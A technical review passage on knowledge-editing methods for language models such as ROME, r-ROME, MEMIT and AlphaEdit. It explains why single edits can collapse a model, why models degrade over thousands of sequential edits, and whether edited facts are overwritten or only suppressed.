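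Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first token in a model that reads from left to right can attend only to itself. In the encoder of T5-3B, where attention runs in both directions, they found no difference between first tokens and later ones. T5 also differs from GPT models in other ways, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Massive activations

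Separate research explains much of the mechanism. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries in a model's hidden states are enormous. In Llama2-7b, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These entries occur at fixed coordinates, and in GPT-2 only on the first token, whatever that token is. Their values barely change with the input. Setting four of them to zero destroyed Llama2-7b's performance, but fixing them at their average values had no effect, so they seem to act as constants. Later tokens also attend heavily to the tokens with these entries, a pattern known as an attention sink.

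These huge entries would make first-token keys alike. A transformer rescales each hidden state to a standard size before using it. If a few entries dominate, rescaling pushes the others close to zero, and different tokens end up with nearly the same vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this for the rescaling before attention. The MLP, from which ROME takes its keys, has a similar step, so the same effect would explain the tight cluster in GPT-2 XL, but this is an inference because they did not study ROME's keys.

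Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. Because a first token attends only to itself, attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns the token's vector towards a direction that one or two early layers amplify strongly. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger to a single entry in the input of the amplifying MLP. Massive activations appear once that entry passes a threshold. This mechanism depends on the first token attending only to itself, which remains true when its position embedding is changed. The mechanism is therefore consistent with the failure of the swap in Llama2-7b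 and perhaps in GPT-J.

GPT-2 appears to work differently. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Its later tokens give 56% of their attention to the first position on average. Replacing the first position's embedding with the second's cut that share to 1.7%, while blanking out the first word but keeping its position left the share at 56%. In this model, the first MLP layer turns the position embedding into massive activations. This is consistent with the result in GPT-2 XL, where the swap greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

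Yang and colleagues found no clustering of first-token keys in Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b or Llama3-8b, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that first-token vectors in Llama2-7b point in almost the same direction after the early layers. If Yang and colleagues left the start marker in place for this measurement, their "first" tokens were actually second tokens, and the two findings don't conflict.

The 21 edits with subjects ending in a full stop collapse Llama2-7b even with its start marker in place, and the reason remains unexplained. C-ROME prevents these collapses too, so mismatched keys are involved, but Yang and colleagues did not investigate why a full stop should matter. They noted that such cases are rare and that the same edits leave GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b almost unchanged.

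The work on massive activations suggests an answer. In Llama2-7b, Sun, Chen and colleagues also found them at the first full stop or line break in a text. In a bare prompt about "Call Cobbs, Jr.", the subject's last token is that first full stop. Judging by the examples in *Rebuilding ROME*, ROME's random prefixes end in full stops, so with a prefix the subject's full stop is no longer the first. The two keys would then differ for much the same reason as they do for "France" in GPT-2 XL. This is an inference, and "Bandai Co., Ltd." fits it only if the tokenizer merges the earlier full stop with the comma after it. Checking for massive activations at the end of these 21 subjects, with and without a prefix, would test it.

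### Repairing the code

Gupta and colleagues tried both ways of making the keys consistent. Their r-ROME uses the prefixed key everywhere, which is the published formula and the same correction as C-ROME. Their p-ROME uses the unprefixed key everywhere. They then made 5,000 COUNTERFACT edits in sequence on GPT-J. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three:

| GPT-J after 5,000 sequential edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Overall score |
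|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME code | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

With the original code, a disabling edit eventually ruins the run. With r-ROME, the updates are orders of magnitude smaller and grow smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model still deteriorates over long sequences of edits. Locality improves much less than the other two measures.

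The repair barely changes the average scores for single edits, as expected for such a rare fault. With r-ROME, the overall score rises from 89.32 to 92.22 on GPT-J and falls from 89.35 to 89.18 on GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues' claim of better generalization holds only for GPT-J.

The averages also obscure how poorly C-ROME works on the facts that used to cause collapse. Yang and colleagues found that its edits to these facts took effect only 5.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama2-7b, compared with more than 90% for ordinary facts. The two-dimensional example predicts this. With k̄ everywhere, the edit is harmless, but the change at kᵘ is 0.03 / 9 of the intended one, or one part in 300, so the edit has almost no effect on the bare prompt.

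Their remedy is to put one of the random prefixes from the editing stage in front of the prompt at test time as well. Efficacy then rises to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% in Llama2-7b. Generalization to paraphrases stays low, at 17% to 33%, compared with 42% to 50% for ordinary facts. Yang and colleagues use a different scoring scheme from Gupta and colleagues, so the two papers' generalization scores are not comparable. The remedy is awkward in practice because users would need to know which prompts require a meaningless sentence in front of them.

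p-ROME has the opposite weakness. In the example, its denominator is about 4, so the edit works fully at kᵘ, but at k̄ it makes only 0.03 / 4 of the intended change, less than 1%. The new fact would hold when the subject opens the text and disappear when anything comes before it. Across ordinary single edits to GPT-2 XL the loss is milder: p-ROME's generalization is 88.7%, against 95.8% for r-ROME.

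Possibly neither key can work for these subjects, though this too is inferred from the measurements and has not been tested. If first-token keys in GPT-2 XL's edited layer are almost identical, an edit that changes the layer's output for an opening "France" must make almost the same change for an opening "Xbox" or "Minecraft", because a matrix gives the same output for identical inputs. The keys do differ slightly, and multiplying by C⁻¹ magnifies directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so some of the difference between subjects might be recoverable. Editing "France" with p-ROME and then checking the layer's output for "Xbox" would settle this.

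The unedited model can complete prompts that begin with "France", so it must retain information about the first word somehow. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the meaning of such a token may move to other positions in the early layers, before massive activations dominate the first position. If so, when a prompt begins with a one-token subject, the model does not retrieve facts about it from the place where ROME writes them, the middle-layer MLP at the subject's last token.

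### The unrepaired code in 2026

The original fault is still easy to reproduce. In July 2026, Benz and colleagues made three edits to GPT-2 XL using the ROME code in EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. Editing the model to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica" raised perplexity 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the update, both normally around 10, were off by three orders of magnitude. The other two edits were controls and did no harm. One prompt started with "Sri Lanka", a subject of more than one token. The other, "The capital of Germany is", had a single-token subject in the middle. Three edits are a small sample, but the 2024 explanation predicted all three outcomes.

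With r-ROME, all these measures stayed in their normal range after the China edit. However, they measure the model's stability, not whether the edit succeeded. C-ROME's success rate on such subjects in GPT-2 XL was 5.2%, so the repaired edit may well have failed to change the model's answer that China is in Asia.

EasyEdit offers the correction as a separate method called r-ROME. In a 2024 request titled *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked the library's maintainers to adopt the new code, and they agreed to add it under that name. EasyEdit's 2026 documentation still lists both ROME and r-ROME. It also mentions a November 2024 fix for "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT, without giving details. The China edit still collapsed GPT-2 XL, so that fix either did not correct the mismatched keys or was missing from the version that Benz and colleagues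 used. Researchers who want the published formula can select r-ROME, because "ROME" may still run the faulty code.

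## 2024 to 2026: collapse after many edits, and what edits do inside the model

Matching the keys stops a single edit from collapsing a model, but the developers of r-ROME report that the model still gets worse over thousands of edits. Yang and colleagues left collapse from accumulated edits to later work. It remained unclear why edits that are harmless individually do damage together, and what a successful edit does to the fact it replaces.

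### Gradual forgetting

Gupta and colleagues had already measured the slower decline in January 2024, in the same runs that exposed disabling edits. On GPT-J, nearly every new ROME edit took effect until a disabling edit arrived. But long before then, locality was falling, the model was losing a growing share of its earlier edits, and its scores on four language tasks were drifting down. Each edit in a run had a different subject, so the model was losing facts because of later edits about other subjects. These runs used the original ROME code, whose mismatched keys can explain why the runs ended so abruptly, but the disabling edit cannot have caused the earlier decline.

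MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. Across 2,000 edits made one at a time, GPT-J forgot about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and its task scores held up. But after about 1,400 edits, MEMIT also failed suddenly. The weights of the edited layers had been moving gradually away from their original values, and they jumped at the same point. GPT-2 XL was more fragile and lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before its sudden failure.

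Gupta and colleagues conjectured that a single edit is less likely to disable a model with MEMIT because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers, but its formula suggests a more specific reason.

### Why one MEMIT edit is safe

ROME forces the edited layer to return exactly v* for the subject's key. MEMIT only penalises the layer for missing v*, and weighs that penalty against changes to other outputs. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, give the objective. For one edit to one layer, MEMIT minimises

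λ‖ΔK‖² + ‖(W + Δ)k − v*‖²

where K again holds the keys to preserve and λ is a positive number that sets how much preserving them counts. Write r for v* − Wk, the change that the edit should make. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(λC + kkᵀ) = rkᵀ, and solving for Δ gives

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator. The same key appears on both sides of C⁻¹, so kᵀC⁻¹k cannot be negative and the denominator is always at least λ. This rules out the near-zero denominators behind ROME's disabling edits, but the layer's output for k now moves only part of the way to v*, by the fraction kᵀC⁻¹k / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k). This partial move is consistent with Gupta and colleagues' earlier finding that MEMIT edits fail more often than ROME edits.

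For a given λ and C, the formula also limits the size of Δ relative to r, whatever the key, but it does not limit r itself.

### Norm feedback

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain how the changes can grow from one edit to the next. They track the norm of the edited matrix, ‖W‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To keep the algebra short, let C be the identity matrix. The nth edit then adds

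Δ = (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Here v_old = Wₙ₋₁k is the layer's output before the edit, and v_new is the value that the edit inserts. The squared norm of a sum is the two squared norms plus twice the inner product:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨Wₙ₋₁, Δ⟩

Write d for v_new − v_old. Because Δ is a column vector times a row vector, ‖Δ‖² is ‖d‖²/‖k‖². The inner product is dᵀWₙ₋₁k/‖k‖², which is dᵀv_old/‖k‖². Together the last two terms come to (‖d‖² + 2dᵀv_old)/‖k‖². Since v_new = v_old + d, the bracket is simply ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖², and so

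‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. The identity is exact for ROME with consistent keys, so repairing the code does not prevent this growth. It also holds for a single MEMIT edit to one layer, if v_new is the layer's actual output after the edit.

Larger weights lengthen v_old directly, because v_old is the weight matrix times the key. They also tend to lengthen v_new, because the search for v_new starts from v_old and adds a correction. Growth speeds up only if v_new lengthens faster than v_old, which Liu and colleagues measured but did not prove. In their runs, both squared lengths rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², and v_new's rose more steeply. The gap therefore widens as the matrix grows, so each edit enlarges the matrix by roughly a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount.

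Suppose each edit increases the norm by 1%. After 100 edits the norm is 2.7 times its original value, after 500 it is about 145 times, and after 1,000 it is about 21,000 times. If each edit instead added 1% of the *original* norm, the norm after 1,000 edits would be only 11 times its original value. Real growth is slower, but in MEMIT runs on Llama-3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm rose in nearly a straight line, as it would if the growth compounded.

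### Rescaling the new values

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that takes one line of code. They make 1,000 trial edits on the original model and record the typical length of v_new. During the real run, they rescale every v_new to that length and keep its direction. If the weights have grown, v_old is likely to be longer than the rescaled v_new, in which case the next edit shrinks the matrix.

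They counted a method as collapsed at the first checkpoint where the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and locality was 60 or lower. The table shows how many edits each method had made by then. RECT applies only the most important part of each weight change, and AlphaEdit restricts changes to directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rescaled | GPT-J | GPT-J, rescaled |
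|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | no collapse | 17,000 | no collapse |

The AlphaEdit runs with rescaling covered 20,877 COUNTERFACT edits, made one at a time. These are the scores on Llama-3-8B at the end, in per cent:

| Llama-3-8B after 20,877 edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
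| No edits | 7.18 | 9.39 | 89.79 |
| MEMIT | 50.95 | 50.95 | 49.05 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.27 | 58.75 | 49.98 |
| AlphaEdit, rescaled | 97.95 | 82.71 | 60.44 |

MEMIT's efficacy and generalization scores are identical, and its efficacy and locality scores add up to exactly 100. A model that ranked the two candidate answers the same way for every prompt would produce this pattern, so MEMIT's 51% efficacy doesn't show that half of the edits survived.

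With rescaling, AlphaEdit keeps nearly all of its edits, and most of the general language tasks stay stable, although paraphrase detection declines noticeably. Locality is 29 points below the unedited model's, so Liu and colleagues are too generous in describing the result as free of clear degradation. Their headline figure, an average improvement of 72.2%, also needs care because they compare each editor with and without rescaling just after the version without it has collapsed, when the difference looks large.

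The gains do not seem to come from weakening the edits. On 1,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B, rescaling left MEMIT's efficacy at 98.2% and raised AlphaEdit's from 98% to 99%. Varying the target length from 4.64 to 5.95 changed the overall score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

### Two related accounts

In their 2025 paper, Gupta and colleagues also blame norm growth. On Llama-3-8B, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold, while AlphaEdit doubled them. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger weights adds a larger vector to the hidden state and can override what the other layers contribute. This helps the edits succeed but masks information that other tasks need.

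They also found that editing makes new facts far more probable than facts the model already knew. Unedited Llama-3-8B gives facts it knows an average probability of 0.49, but after edits with EMMET, a version of ROME that can insert many facts at once, the new facts had a probability of 0.99. Their method, ENCORE, stops the search for v* as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context, and adds a penalty on norm growth to the objective. They report 10,000 edits without loss of performance on other tasks.

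In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied UltraEdit and RLEdit, two editors that survive long runs of edits. Both compute their changes from gradients and standardize each gradient using the running mean and spread of all the gradients so far. Removing this step, which the paper calls lifelong normalization, made both editors collapse. When it was kept, edits worked better if others had come before them, because the running statistics were more accurate by then. Assuming that the gradients' distribution changes more and more slowly, Ma and colleagues prove that normalization, combined with a penalty on large changes, keeps the updates limited in size and increasingly close to orthogonal, so that they interfere less with one another.

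In all three accounts, the collapse results from the way updates build up, and all three remedies limit the size of the updates. Ma and colleagues also consider their direction. Updates of a safe size can still interfere if they point in similar directions, which may explain why MEMIT with rescaled values collapses on Llama-3-8B after 1,500 edits.

The edit counts in these studies are not directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues inserted 100 facts with each weight change, so their 10,000 edits changed the weights 100 times. Ma and colleagues made 20,000 edits in 200 steps. Liu and colleagues changed the weights 20,877 times, and UltraEdit then reached only 60% efficacy on COUNTERFACT with Llama-3-8B. Batching may account for part of the difference in results.

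### Does an edit overwrite the old fact?

Even a stable edit may leave the original fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether that fact can still be recovered after a ROME edit. They trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited weight matrix. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the matrix, where a one keeps the edited weight and a zero sets it to zero. The training objective favored making the original answer more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

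They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that it had not been trained on. In GPT-2 XL, it removed 10% of the edited layer's weights and reversed 82% of the edits, meaning that the original answer became more probable than the new one. Without the mask, the original answer was more probable in 0.2% of cases for edited models in general. With the mask, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77% of cases. The mask also reversed 77% of edits to ten kinds of relation that were absent from training. It was less effective on other models, reversing 79% of unseen edits in a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 and 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, where it had to remove 15% of the weights.

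One mask cannot contain the answers to 1,700 facts it was never trained on, so the information must survive in the edited model. Holmov and colleagues conclude that edits suppress facts rather than overwrite them, and propose a mechanism they call overattention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushes the model towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it pushed towards the old answer before the edit. Attention in later layers amplifies this signal, while the later MLP layers behave much as they did before. The mask removes the surge in attention. Keeping it in place during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%.

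The recovery result is strong, but it does not fully establish that ROME suppresses the old fact rather than overwriting it. Hase and colleagues' results allow for several layers holding copies of a fact, so ROME could overwrite one copy while others survive. Disabling the edited layer's new signal would then bring back the old answer, just as it would under suppression. The drop to 38% is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because zeroing a tenth of a layer might hinder editing wherever the zeros fall. Testing a random mask of the same size would measure that effect.

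Benz and colleagues found a similar contrast in one example. When unedited GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", "South" becomes its leading candidate at about layer 42. After a ROME edit changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" leads from layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored birthplace with another, "Germany" should have taken the lead at a similar depth.

### Negation and other tests of knowledge

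If an edit works by pushing the model towards one word, the model should produce that word even where it makes no sense. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. They edited a model to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, inserting "is not English" and testing with "is". In both cases, answering "English" contradicts the edit.

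They tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT but not ROME, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the edited answer after MEMIT edits. That answer counts as a success only in the first column.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COUNTERFACT (multi-edit version) | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
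| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

On the first three datasets, adding "not" to the prompt makes little difference to how often the models give the edited answer. Liu and colleagues compare the edits to adversarial attacks, which find a meaningless shortcut to a chosen output. But their claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is overstated, because on Wiki-Counterfact, models edited with the nine methods gave the edited answer to "is not" prompts only 4% to 8% of the time.

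The failure is understandable because these editors write the new value at the subject's last token, which comes before "is not". The value inserted at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether or not a negation follows. Later layers would have to account for the negation, and a very strong push towards "English" makes that harder. If the unedited model also completes the negated prompt with "French", the answer it learned in training, some of the fault lies in how the model handles negation.

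Liu and colleagues avoided this problem with a second test, which asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the edited answer appeared 93.4% of the time in the ordinary COUNTERFACT test, but the model answered correctly for only 37.3% of the statements in the true-or-false test. Whether an edit works can also depend on the form of the prompt. In their January 2024 study, Gupta and colleagues inserted facts as questions and answers, then asked for the same facts as sentences to complete. About 70% of the successful edits did not carry over to the sentences. One model was edited to answer "Harvard University" when asked where Herb Pomeroy went to college, but wrote "Oxford University" when it completed a sentence about the same fact.

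The more stable editors don't solve this either. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit with rescaled values scored 16.7% after 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000 on MQuAKE questions that require combining an edited fact with others. Rescaling prevented the collapse to nearly zero seen with the other editors, but most answers were already wrong after 100 edits.

### What a defender could reply

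Some of the evidence against locate-then-edit methods is weaker than critics suggest. For example, the evidence that causal tracing is unstable across paraphrases comes from a handful of prompts, and Benz and colleagues note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. If the middle layers are interchangeable, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, causal tracing could identify different layers for different wordings without contradicting their account.

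The negation tests also came after 2,000 edits, and the accumulated updates may have exaggerated the push towards edited answers. In the one-at-a-time runs, MEMIT had collapsed on Llama-3-8B by 400 edits. The negation study kept efficacy high by batching edits and using an improved way of retaining earlier ones, but that doesn't rule out the exaggeration. Repeating the test after a single edit would separate the effect of the edit itself from the effect of accumulation.

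The best defense of editing is that it can be useful without erasing anything. Someone who wants a model to give a new answer to a familiar question may not care whether the old answer survives in the weights, and with AlphaEdit and rescaling, the model gives the new answer reliably after about 20,000 edits. This justifies editing as a way to control outputs, but not when the old fact must be gone, as when a developer wants to remove private or dangerous information, or when the model has to reason from the new fact.
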